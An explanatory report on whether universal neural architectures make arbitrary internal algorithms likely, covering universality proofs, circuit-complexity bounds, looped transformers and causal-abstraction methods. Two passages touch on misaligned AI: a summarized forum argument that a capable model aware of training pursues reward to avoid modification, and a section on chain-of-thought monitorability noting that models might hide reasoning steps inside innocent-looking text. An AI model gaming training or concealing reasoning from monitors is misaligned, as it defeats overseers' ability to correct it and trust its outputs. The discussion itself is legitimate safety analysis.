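# Whether universal computational substrates make arbitrary internal computation likely in trained neural networks

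## The question, the basic terms and the argument for a yes

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers in it. Designers fix the shape of the formula, and a training procedure then sets the numbers by making small corrections against a mass of examples. Some of these formulas are universal: with the right numbers, and given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that a computer program can. (The other common word is Turing-complete, after Alan Turing, whose imaginary machine of 1936 became the standard definition of a computation.)

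A universal system could run a sorting routine, a route planner or a weather simulation. One might infer that a large trained network probably does run programs like these, including some unrelated to its task, without anyone having put them there. Whether that inference is sound depends on how training sets the network's weights and on what exactly one expects to find inside.

### Networks, weights and training

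A neural network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Fitting a straight line y = ax + b to data also involves adjusting parameters, but only two. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains that each choice of a and b, such as a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, gives a different candidate model. Deep learning replaces the line with a large neural network, which today can have billions of weights or more. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the output to the next layer.

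No formula gives the best weights directly, so training has to search for them. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes a network with a four-letter alphabet learning to spell "hello". With its initial random weights, the network sees "h" and assigns a score of 2.2 to the correct next letter, "e", and 4.1 to the wrong letter "o". A loss function turns errors like this into a single number. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the procedure moves each weight slightly in that direction. The score for "e" might rise to 2.3. After many repetitions, the predictions come to match the training text. This procedure is called gradient descent. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the direction from a small batch of examples at each step. The procedure uses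 only the loss and its slope, and nothing in it refers to algorithms.

Karpathy's network was recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence item by item and updates an internal state, applying the same weights at every step. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, revisits that essay to find out what people used before the transformer, the design behind current large language models. A transformer takes in a whole stretch of text at once and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from other positions (in a language model, only earlier ones), and a small network then processes each position separately. The output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. One such run, called a single pass, has a fixed number of sequential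 steps. The model can get more steps by writing intermediate text and reading it back on later passes, a practice known as chain of thought.

### Functions, algorithms and short programs

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever steps produce it. An algorithm is a particular sequence of steps, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

A printed table of the products of all pairs of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries. A pupil who has learned long multiplication needs only the single-digit table and some rules for shifting and carrying. The pupil and the big table give identical answers for two-digit numbers, so they compute the same function over that range. But long multiplication also works for 123 × 456, which isn't in the table. A network that gives correct answers on inputs like its training examples could be using something like the table or something like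 long multiplication, and the correct answers alone don't show which. In this report, a general internal algorithm means a procedure inside the network that works across a broad class of inputs or tasks, beyond those in training.

Long multiplication is also much shorter to write down than a multiplication table that covers large numbers. A standard measure of this kind of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or function. The string "01" repeated half a million times has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Switching from one programming language to another changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

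In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of learning on the idea of choosing a universal computer's program by coin flips. On a suitably defined machine, a given program of L bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$, so a program ten bits shorter comes up about a thousand times as often. Solomonoff's program prior is this probability over programs, which falls exponentially with their length. His ideal learner starts from the prior, discards every program that contradicts the data so far, and predicts with the rest, weighted by their prior probabilities. Nobody can run this learner exactly, because the calculation is uncomputable, but it gives a precise meaning to "prefer the simplest explanation".

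### The argument

Call the system whose settings determine which computation runs, such as a network architecture with its weights, the substrate. The case for a yes then goes like this:

1. The substrate can express any computation. For each one, some setting of the weights carries it out.
2. What the substrate can express, a typical setting of its weights has a fair chance of running.
3. Training preserves that chance or raises it.

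Therefore a trained network probably contains algorithms that nobody selected for.

Only the claim about expression is supported by theorems. Yang's *Turing Machines and RNNs*, for instance, presents a proof that every Turing machine has an equivalent recurrent network whose weights are fractions. A theorem of this type establishes that each machine has at least one suitable setting of the weights. It doesn't establish what networks with other settings compute, so it doesn't show that suitable settings are common.

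So the claim about typical weights needs a further argument. I suspect many readers will find the claim appealing because they picture a universal computer whose input is chosen by coin flips, where random input does run programs and short programs turn up often.

If random weights behaved like random programs, short algorithms would be common in them, but long ones would almost never appear. A specific 1,000-bit program has a probability of $2^{-1000}$ on each draw, and no real network has enough parts to make its appearance likely. So even the most favourable comparison supports the claim only for short programs. It is also much stronger support for the claim that some algorithm or other will appear than for the claim that any given one will, and anyone making the argument needs to specify which they mean.

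The claim about training matters because gradient descent moves the weights away from their initial values. It may build algorithms that random weights almost never contain, or it may just as well overwrite whatever the initial weights computed.

### What "algorithms nobody selected for" could mean

Suppose a network learns to predict text that contains many sums. It might learn a procedure for addition that works on sums it never saw in training, which would be a general procedure useful for the task. It might also contain a routine that tests whether numbers are prime but never affects its output. That would be arbitrary internal computation, meaning computation of any kind, including kinds that don't help with the task. Finding the addition procedure would not be evidence for the primality test. People who accept the argument's conclusion often have only one of these kinds of computation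 in mind, and the evidence for the two differs greatly.

"Without deliberate selection" is just as ambiguous. It may mean only that the designers did not aim at the algorithm. Nearly everything inside a trained network is unselected in that sense, including the addition procedure, because designers choose the data, the architecture and the loss and leave the algorithms to training. But training still favoured the addition procedure, because a network that can add predicts sums better, which lowers the loss. The primality test is unselected in a much stronger sense, because the designers did not aim at it, it did not lower the loss, and the training procedure had no bias towards it.

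When the loss favours an algorithm, the loss explains why the algorithm is there, and the substrate only has to be able to run it. That usually takes less than full universality, since a network can add ten-digit numbers without being able to run every program. When nothing favours an algorithm, the argument for expecting it depends entirely on the claim that typical weights run a good share of the algorithms the substrate can express.

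### Who has argued in this direction

In a 2015 essay, Karpathy uses the slogan "training recurrent nets is optimization over programs". He mentions that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, but immediately warns against reading much into this and asks the reader to forget it.

A forum post, *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, comes closer. Its background section states that a large enough network can approximate any algorithm, that language models are Turing-complete, and that developers have no control over which algorithms training produces. The post's main argument is that a sufficiently capable system that knows it is in training will pursue high reward to avoid modification, whatever its ultimate goals, so reward doesn't distinguish between goals, the gradient on them is zero, and they end up random. The post therefore claims that something inside a network is unselected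 in the strong sense. But the claim covers only the goals of an agent whose abilities training has heavily selected, and a footnote allows for a bias towards goals with short descriptions. In the comments, a critic objected that the approximation theorem requires a bounded range of inputs and that transformers are not Turing-complete. The author replied that this made no difference to the argument, which seems right, because the argument depends on the claim about reward and doesn't need universality.

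Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use expressiveness more carefully in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask when a trained network will itself be an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Their example is TreeQN, an agent whose designers built in a tree search over future states. They write that one could imagine an ordinary agent of the same family learning a similar algorithm if the network that estimates the value of its actions were a "sufficiently expressive approximator". They also point to experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms.

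Expressiveness makes a computation possible but does little by itself to make it likely. Hubinger and colleagues say that a larger space of algorithms makes a learned optimizer more likely, assuming that training favours one. The optimizer has to be useful for the task, and gradient descent has to be able to reach it by steps that mostly improve performance. The optimization they call "unintended" is therefore something the loss favours, even though the programmers didn't intend it. They called the conditions for it "very poorly understood".

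### Furman's case for program search

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) makes the fullest recent case that networks learn algorithms. He proposes that deep learning works because it performs a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data, somewhat like a practical version of Solomonoff induction. The idea has circulated for years, and Furman does not claim it as his own. *Short Programs = Best Generalization*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, describes a similar view in which short programs generalize best, training finds small circuits instead, and why training can find them is mostly a mystery.

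Furman uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. He sets aside the trivial sense in which every network is a program because a computer can execute it. He compares a network to a configurable chip, a generic grid of logic components that an engineer sets up as a specific circuit. The architecture is the grid, and the learned weights are the configuration.

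He starts with networks that researchers have taken apart. One is a small transformer that first memorized sums in modular (clock-style) arithmetic and later switched to a general trigonometric method. Another is InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a neuron that responds to dog heads draws on neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and in which the same edge detectors serve many different objects. Furman grants that these might be odd exceptions, and that such clean results are very rare. So he leans on indirect evidence as well:

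- To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs to within an error ε, any continuous method needs a number of parameters that grows at least like $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$, where r measures smoothness. If d/r were 100, halving the error would multiply the parameters by about $10^{30}$. Networks of practical size succeed on images with a million inputs, so the functions they learn must have special structure. Having an efficient program is a good candidate, because networks of moderate size can represent whatever a Boolean circuit (a wiring of simple logic gates) of moderate size computes.
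- The same image network that generalizes well from real labels will also memorize random ones. A search that prefers simple programs would behave this way, finding a short rule where one exists and falling back on a long table where none does.
- Networks with different architectures, trained on the same task, often develop internal representations that a simple linear map can convert into one another, as though they were arriving at related solutions.

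None of this is an argument that universality makes a computation likely. Furman's account includes a very broad space of programs, but as he says, the search succeeds because of a strong preference within that space. A preference for simple programs also counts against arbitrary computation, because a primality test that the task doesn't need makes a program longer without improving its fit to the data. If Furman is right, general procedures useful for the task become more likely and useless ones less so.

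He acknowledges gaps in the argument. Nobody has formally defined "the program" that a set of continuous weights implements. If the weights change smoothly from a network with some subroutine to one without it, there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. It is also unknown how a procedure that uses only local slopes could find good programs when every known version of Solomonoff's method takes exponential time or worse. He is confident about supervised learning and text prediction, but less so about reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

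Commenters questioned these points. One argued that since all networks of a given architecture have the same number of weights, they are all programs of the same length, so Furman must be talking about simple functions. Furman answered that an "effective program" sits between the weights and the function. Dead neurons and redundant parts can make this program far smaller than the weight count suggests, and two networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to further training. That is a good reason to distinguish algorithms from functions, although it relies on the idea of an effective program, which he admits he cannot yet define. The same commenter noted that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) affect how well networks generalize, which suggests that they need some bias beyond algorithmic simplicity. Another commenter,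 with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab, at first saw little in the essay beyond the truism that programs are fancy curves. After some discussion he was surprised that anyone doubted the thesis, but he expected trained networks to resemble evolved programs, which are modular in many ways but have a lot of "crazy coupling", and are fairly simple rather than the simplest possible.

The most damaging objection to the argument from universality is that training may not find a circuit even when the network can represent it. A commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine k easy judgements about images into one answer, by a rule that flips whenever any single judgement flips. Training on the final answer alone stalled at around k = 4, but adding the separate judgements as targets made it work up to about k = 20. This should not be surprising, according to a comment on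 another post, *deep learning is function approximation*, because a small circuit can be hard to find among vastly many others that fit the same evidence. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant doubts that SGD could invent most mathematical concepts at any physically possible scale, even though they would be useful for prediction.

Furman gave a sharper example, pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce outputs that look random to any observer with a realistic amount of computing time. A large enough network can express one, with the generator written into its weights. SGD will "basically never" find it, because a training run that did so in reasonable time would break the cryptography that depends on such functions. The first commenter asked whether a network's preference among functions might simply be the probability that random weights compute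 them, just as Solomonoff's prior is the probability that random bits do. Furman guessed that this was perhaps 80% of the explanation, and cited pseudorandom functions as an example of what it leaves out. Random weights have some chance of computing one, but trained weights have practically none, so training does not always preserve a function's probability under random weights.

Furman had described Boolean circuits as a universal model of computation. A reader in the thread pointed out that the standard notion is not Turing-complete, and Furman agreed. A single circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, so universality requires an infinite family of circuits, one for each length, all generated by a single program. This correction bears on the claim about expression because an ordinary feedforward network with a fixed number of inputs corresponds to one member of that family.

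## In what sense a neural network is a universal computer

People often call feedforward networks universal because of the universal approximation theorem, which several researchers proved independently in 1989. The theorem is about continuous functions on a bounded region, such as the inputs between −10 and 10, and doesn't involve Turing machines. For any such function and any error margin ε > 0, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. The number of units the layer needs depends on the function, the region and ε, and may be enormous.

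A rectified linear unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Plotted against a single input, the output of a network of these units is a line with finitely many corners. It can follow a sine wave as closely as anyone likes between −10 and 10, but the line is straight after its last corner, so it stops following the wave. A short program for the sine function has no such limit. The theorem also doesn't specify how the network computes the function. One way to prove it is to build a narrow bump at each of many points and set its height to the function's value there, which makes the network a lookup table, like the printed multiplication table. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect algorithms inside a network.

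### Recurrent networks with exact fractions

A Turing machine has a finite list of rules, a finite set of states and an unlimited tape of cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and switches state. To imitate every such machine, a network needs memory that can grow and no fixed limit on its number of steps.

A recurrent network gets the steps from its loop. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found the memory in the digits of its numbers. Cut the tape at the machine's current cell, and each half behaves like a stack, a pile with only the top item in reach. A single unit can store a whole stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 (top first) becomes

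$$q = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} = \tfrac{55}{64}.$$

To put a 0 on top, the network divides q by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 119/256. To remove the top item, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts the top digit. To read the top item, it computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The answer is always 0 or 1, because no stack has a value from 1/2 up to 3/4. These operations require only multiplying by constants, adding and clipping, which is what the units do, so a fixed number of units can run any machine's rules.

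The proof assumes unlimited time and exact fractions. The second assumption is more demanding because the network stores a whole stack in a single number, and each item takes up two more binary digits. An ordinary 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so it holds about 26 items, and the 16-bit numbers common in deep learning hold only a few. An error of one part in a million corrupts everything from about the tenth item down. Once a computer rounds the numbers, the network has finitely many possible states and is no longer universal. If the weights could be arbitrary real numbers, such networks could solve problems that no Turing machine can solve, because one weight could hold an infinite table of answers.

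### Transformers that write down their steps

A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the standard universality proofs let the model write text and read it back. A small machine illustrates this by counting upward in binary until it runs out of digits. Its states are C (carry) and R (return), and it starts in C on the rightmost digit.

- In C, on a 1: write 0, move left, stay in C.
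- In C, on a 0: write 1, move right, switch to R.
- In C, on a blank: halt.
- In R, on a 0 or 1: leave it, move right, stay in R.
- In R, on a blank: leave it, move left, switch to C.

Suppose the input is 01, with the digits in cells 1 and 2. A model that imitates the machine writes one line per step. (The last column is only there to help the reader follow the run.)

| Line | State | Cell | Reads | Leaves | Then | Digits afterwards |
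|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 2 | 1 | 0 | left | 00 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | right | 10 |
| 3 | R | 2 | 0 | 0 | right | 10 |
| 4 | R | 3 | blank | blank | left | 10 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 11 |
| 6 | R | 3 | blank | blank | left | 11 |
| 7 | C | 2 | 1 | 0 | left | 10 |
| 8 | C | 1 | 1 | 0 | left | 00 |
| 9 | C | 0 | blank | blank | halt | 00 |

To produce line 7, the model gets the new state and cell from line 6 and the rules. Line 6 doesn't include the content of cell 2. The input had a 1 there, line 1 changed it to 0, and line 5 changed it back to 1. So attention has to fetch the most recent line about cell 2, and then a small feedforward network looks up the rule for state C reading a 1. Every later line takes the same amount of work, however long the run, so a model with a fixed number of layers can keep going.

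Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic published the first full proof of this kind in 2021. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews it and its successors. Pérez and colleagues used a transformer with separate parts for reading the input and for writing. For each machine step, it wrote one token (a word, piece of a word or other symbol) encoding the state, the symbol written and the head's movement. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues instead showed that a transformer can imitate a recurrent network, and then relied on Siegelmann and Sontag's result. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the method of Pérez and colleagues to the one-part design that language models use, with some changes to its attention and normalization.

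The format of the lines can be chosen freely. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) uses a format chosen to be easier to learn, in which every cell has its own label and the model records how a cell's content changed. The model finds the present content by comparing how often the cell has turned into each symbol, so it never has to search for the latest entry. The paper also proves that, in ordinary formats with a fixed set of symbols, written steps no longer make the model universal if it must learn a method that works at any length.

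### A fixed model with a growing window

In the constructions up to 2024, either the precision of the model's numbers or the size of its internal vectors has to grow with the input, so these proofs arguably describe a series of ever larger models. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes the need for this growth by keeping the model's size fixed and lengthening only its context window, the stretch of recent text on which the next token depends.

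Li and Wang treat the context window as a queue, as in a Post machine, which removes a symbol from the front of a queue at each step and may add one at the back. A Post machine can simulate any Turing machine by cycling the tape's contents through the queue. Li and Wang's transformer needs only one layer with one attention operation, and each of its tokens records a tape symbol and a state. At each step, attention retrieves the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and a feedforward network looks up the rule and produces the next token. The oldest token then drops out of the window.

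The window needs to be only about as long as the stretch of tape that the machine uses, but the model writes much more. A run of t steps on s cells takes on the order of t × s tokens, because a move to the left means sending the queue almost all the way round. From this Li and Wang derived an exact result. For any window length s(n) that is at least the input length n,

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)],$$

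meaning that fixed-size transformers with a window proportional to s(n) solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with memory proportional to s(n). One half of the proof is the queue. For the other half, a Turing machine stores the last s(n) tokens, computes the next one as the transformer would, deletes the oldest and carries on.

The proof also relies on idealizations. It assumes that the model always outputs its top choice and that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring token, whereas real models spread attention over many tokens. The model is not entirely fixed either, because the numbers that mark each token's distance from the newest one have to change when the window grows. Li and Wang give a formula for this change, but a trained model does not come with one.

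A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. Applying the theorem to a universal machine yields a single transformer that can compute anything computable if the prompt contains the right description. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, had already built a transformer whose weights stay fixed while only the prompt changes. They noted that their proof relies on idealized attention and an unlimited context, and that the existence of such a transformer does not mean that training produces one. Other researchers have since argued for universality in untrained models and in Google's Gemini under a fixed prompt.

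Actual models have a fixed maximum window. If the window holds s tokens from a vocabulary of size V, it can contain at most about $V^s$ different sequences, and the next token depends only on which sequence it contains. A model that always outputs its top choice must eventually return to an earlier sequence, and from then on it repeats itself forever. This makes it a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens give around $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ states.

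A laptop is a finite automaton in the same sense, and it is still reasonable to call it a universal computer. When a laptop runs out of memory, adding a disk lets the same program continue on larger inputs. A trained model is only partly comparable, because lengthening its context window doesn't guarantee that whatever procedure it followed will still work.

### What a single pass can do

On an input of n zeros, the counting machine takes $4\cdot 2^n - n - 3$ steps. For 20 digits that is 4,194,281 steps. A model with a hundred layers can't carry out those steps one after another in a single pass. It could still give the right final answer by printing 20 zeros, since the digits always end up as zeros. It would then have computed the machine's function without running its algorithm.

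For some machines no such shortcut exists. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, implies that some problems solvable in about $2^n$ steps can't be solved by any method whose running time grows only as a power of n. A single pass over n tokens takes roughly n² operations times a constant. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no setting of the weights lets a fixed stack of layers give the final answer of every machine in one pass for runs of every length.

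Merrill and Sabharwal proved a tighter bound in 2023. A single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC0 is the class of problems that Boolean circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it, and the gates may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Attention amounts to taking weighted averages, and these circuits can do the adding, multiplying and dividing that a whole transformer layer needs. Stacking L layers multiplies the depth by L, but L doesn't depend on the input, so the total depth stays fixed.

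Circuits this shallow can solve some problems that seem to require many sequential steps. A sequential machine can determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by flipping a bit each time it reads a 1. A shallow circuit can instead test in parallel, for every k, whether at least k of the inputs are 1, and then check whether the largest k that passes is odd. It uses many gates instead of many steps. Sorting and long multiplication are also in TC0.

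Deeply nested sentences are difficult for transformers of fixed depth. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) uses sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". To evaluate one, a reader has to settle the inner parts before the outer ones, and the nesting can be deeper than any given number of transformer layers. This problem is complete for the class NC1, which means that if circuits of fixed depth could solve it, they could solve everything in that class. Theorists assume that they can't. Under that assumption, no transformer of fixed depth evaluates such sentences correctly at every depth in a single pass. Kraus and colleagues mention that tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably outside TC0 too.

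Like the universality theorems, these bounds concern what happens as problems grow. They don't rule out any particular small computation, so a real model with a hundred layers may evaluate every nested sentence it ever receives. Nor do the universality theorems show that a trained network contains any particular computation. But the argument that arbitrary internal computation is likely began with the claim that the substrate can express any computation, and that claim is false for a transformer's single pass.

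### Weights, prompt and written steps

When a language model runs the counting machine, the machine's rules could be in any of three places. Training might have put them into the weights, so that the model counts whenever its input contains a binary number and a request to count. A user might have typed the five rules into the prompt. Or the model might have worked out the rules, written them in its chain of thought, and then followed them.

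The counter is an internal algorithm only if its rules are in the weights. If the rules are in the prompt, the network contains an interpreter, a procedure for following rules that somebody supplies. Finding such a general procedure in a trained network would be significant, but the network would contain a counting routine only in the sense that a computer with Python installed contains every possible Python program. Li and Wang point out that the prompt needn't even describe the task, since the weights could encode a machine that searches for a suitable program by itself. Only the search procedure would then be internal, not the programs it finds.

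Rules that the model has written down are a mixed case. The weights produced them, but the network then processes them much as it would a user's instructions. The run is divided in the same way: the procedure that produces each line is inside the network, while the record of the tape is in the text, so deleting the text loses the count. This is a problem for citing transformer universality as evidence of hidden computation, because in these proofs the machine's entire memory is in text that anyone can read.

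A transformer keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens, and later tokens draw on them. In the standard design, these results flow only from lower layers to higher ones, even when they pass from one token to the next. A chain of dependent steps inside the network therefore cannot be longer than the stack of layers, unless it goes through a written token. A primality test for numbers of any size would have to fit within that depth if none of its steps were written out.

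### Loops inside the network

Some newer designs add computation steps without adding text. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. The Universal Transformer introduced this idea in 2018. It applied one block of layers repeatedly and could learn when to stop at each position. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives a 2026 model called Nanbeige4.2-3B as a simple example. It runs every token through its full stack of 22 blocks twice, so the token passes through 44 blocks although the model stores weights for only 22.

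With an unlimited number of rounds, such a network could run a Turing machine entirely internally. Each tape cell has its own position in the input, and the position of the current cell also stores the machine's state. In every round, each position reads its two neighbors to determine whether the head is leaving or arriving, then updates its own content. One round then performs the step shown in one line of the table above, without writing any text. But the tape can't be longer than the input, and the number of rounds has to grow with the length of the run. A model that always makes four rounds is equivalent to a deeper stack of layers, so the TC0 bound still applies to it.

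Transformers could compute more if their depth grew even slowly with input length. Li and Wang cite a 2025 result by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide, without any written steps, whether a path connects two points in a graph. At fixed depth, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

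Trained looped models run for only a few rounds. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes Ouro, a family of models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens with four rounds per token. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched other models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. Controlled experiments traced this advantage to better use of stored knowledge, since looping did not increase how much the models could store. The larger version has 48 blocks, so four rounds make 192 block applications per token.

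Further rounds bring diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports tests of a four-layer model looped one to twelve times. Its accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same amount. Raschka describes a model with 3.5 billion weights, trained with randomly varying numbers of rounds so that the user can choose 8, 32 or 64. Its scores on a test of everyday common sense leveled off after about eight rounds, while its mathematics and programming scores improved with more. Of these models, it comes closest to the unlimited loop of the Turing machine construction, but a person sets the number of rounds, and the model can't extend it when a problem needs more.

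In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses looping. OpenAI has not published the design, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, a single pass through Astra still has a fixed and fairly ordinary depth. Even so, the model's ability to reason without writing out its steps has improved a great deal. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

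More depth can explain only part of that. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a model's perplexity falls after its initial training on text. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Some architecture changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence for the link with perplexity. A model can lower its perplexity without gaining any layers. Better-trained models probably get more done in the same number of steps, through the kinds of shortcuts and parallel work that shallow circuits allow. So a growing ability to reason without writing is evidence of better internal procedures, but it doesn't show that the network is any closer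 to universality.

Extra rounds don't simply replace written steps, either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares Ouro models at different numbers of rounds and reports that they wrote roughly the same amount of text on most of eight tasks. A model might also hide steps inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of that, but says Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

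Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's looping than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. Each added round of looping would raise the limit on unwritten computation by a fixed amount. To remove the limit, a company would have to build a model whose number of rounds grows with the problem.

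## When a network can be said to run an algorithm

A trained network consists of numbers, so anyone who claims that it contains an algorithm, such as a primality test, needs a mapping that assigns patterns of those numbers to states of the algorithm. The likelihood of finding an algorithm depends heavily on which mappings are allowed, because with no limits on them, one can find almost any program in almost any object.

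### Rocks, walls and mappings

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because outside radiation keeps changing it. We can therefore label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those in the other minutes "B". Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. In a 1990 lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

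The mapping supplies all of the computation here. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that a list of integers "runs" any program in the same way if one matches integer N with step N. The mapping is then only a list of the program's steps.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in those seven minutes. If an automaton's rules take state A to state B, a system that implements it would have to move to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. This must hold even for transitions that a particular run never uses. A slight change in the rock's surroundings would have sent it through other states, and the mapping doesn't ensure that those states would follow the automaton's rules.

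In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. This may matter for debates about consciousness, but going through the states of one run is not the same as carrying out a general procedure.

The requirement of correct what-if behavior is still easier to meet than it seems. Chalmers describes one device that outputs 0 for every number and another that tests whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the first device also has a record of all its inputs and a dial whose settings stand for other starting states, each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state. One can then map that state to the state the prime tester would have reached. Under this mapping, every what-if statement about the prime tester also holds of the first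 device, even though it does no arithmetic.

Chalmers responds by requiring the algorithm's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the system and change in response to the others as the algorithm specifies, even in combinations that no actual run produces. The record of inputs fails this test because the system moves to the wrong state when a part from one run is combined with parts from another. A fake implementation could pass only if every part recorded all the other parts at every step. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps.

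Chalmers admits that these impossibly large systems still count as implementations under his definition, and that the requirement for separate regions may be too strict. For example, a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place and still runs its program. Most other philosophers who have replied to Putnam and Searle also add constraints on the mapping, according to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, which lists a dozen of them.

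### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers who try to recover algorithms from networks use a test called causal abstraction, which resembles Chalmers's requirement but can be carried out in practice. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result in a particular part, and then adds z.

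Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (5, 4, 4), which gives 13. The intermediate sum is 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. If one replaces the 3 with the 9 in the hypothesized algorithm, the first run should end with 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, record the activations (the numbers the units output) of the suspected part during the second run. Then repeat the first run with those activations written into that part, and let the later layers continue. This is an interchange intervention. Its result depends on what the part contributes:

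| What the swapped part contributes to the answer | Output on (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 |
| z | 7 |
| y | 8 |
| y and z | 9 |
| x | 10 |
| x and z | 11 |
| x and y | 12 |
| all three | 13 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but a part that held 5 and 4 without adding them would also give 12. Ruling that out requires looking for a smaller piece that carries x alone, which would give 10. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper considers five possibilities for each layer: the numbers are still separate, the model has summed one of the three pairs, or it has the total.

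Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. An older method, probing, trains a small model to read a value off the activations. Probing can succeed on information the network never uses, whereas a swap has to change the network's behavior to succeed.

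Networks often spread a value over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons can miss it. Suppose s is the intermediate sum, one neuron holds a = 4s + 3z, another holds b = 3s − 4z, and the next layer computes (7a − b)/25, which equals s + z. In the first run a = 21 and b = −3, and in the second a = 48 and b = 11. Swapping only a into the first run gives 13.56 and swapping only b gives 5.44, so neither neuron appears to hold the sum. The two neurons hold it jointly, as (4a + 3b)/25. Changing only that combination, from 3 to its second-run value of 9, makes the neurons 45 and 15 and the output 12, which is the new s plus the old z.

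Distributed alignment search finds such combinations by gradient descent. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the activations from both runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back before the network continues.

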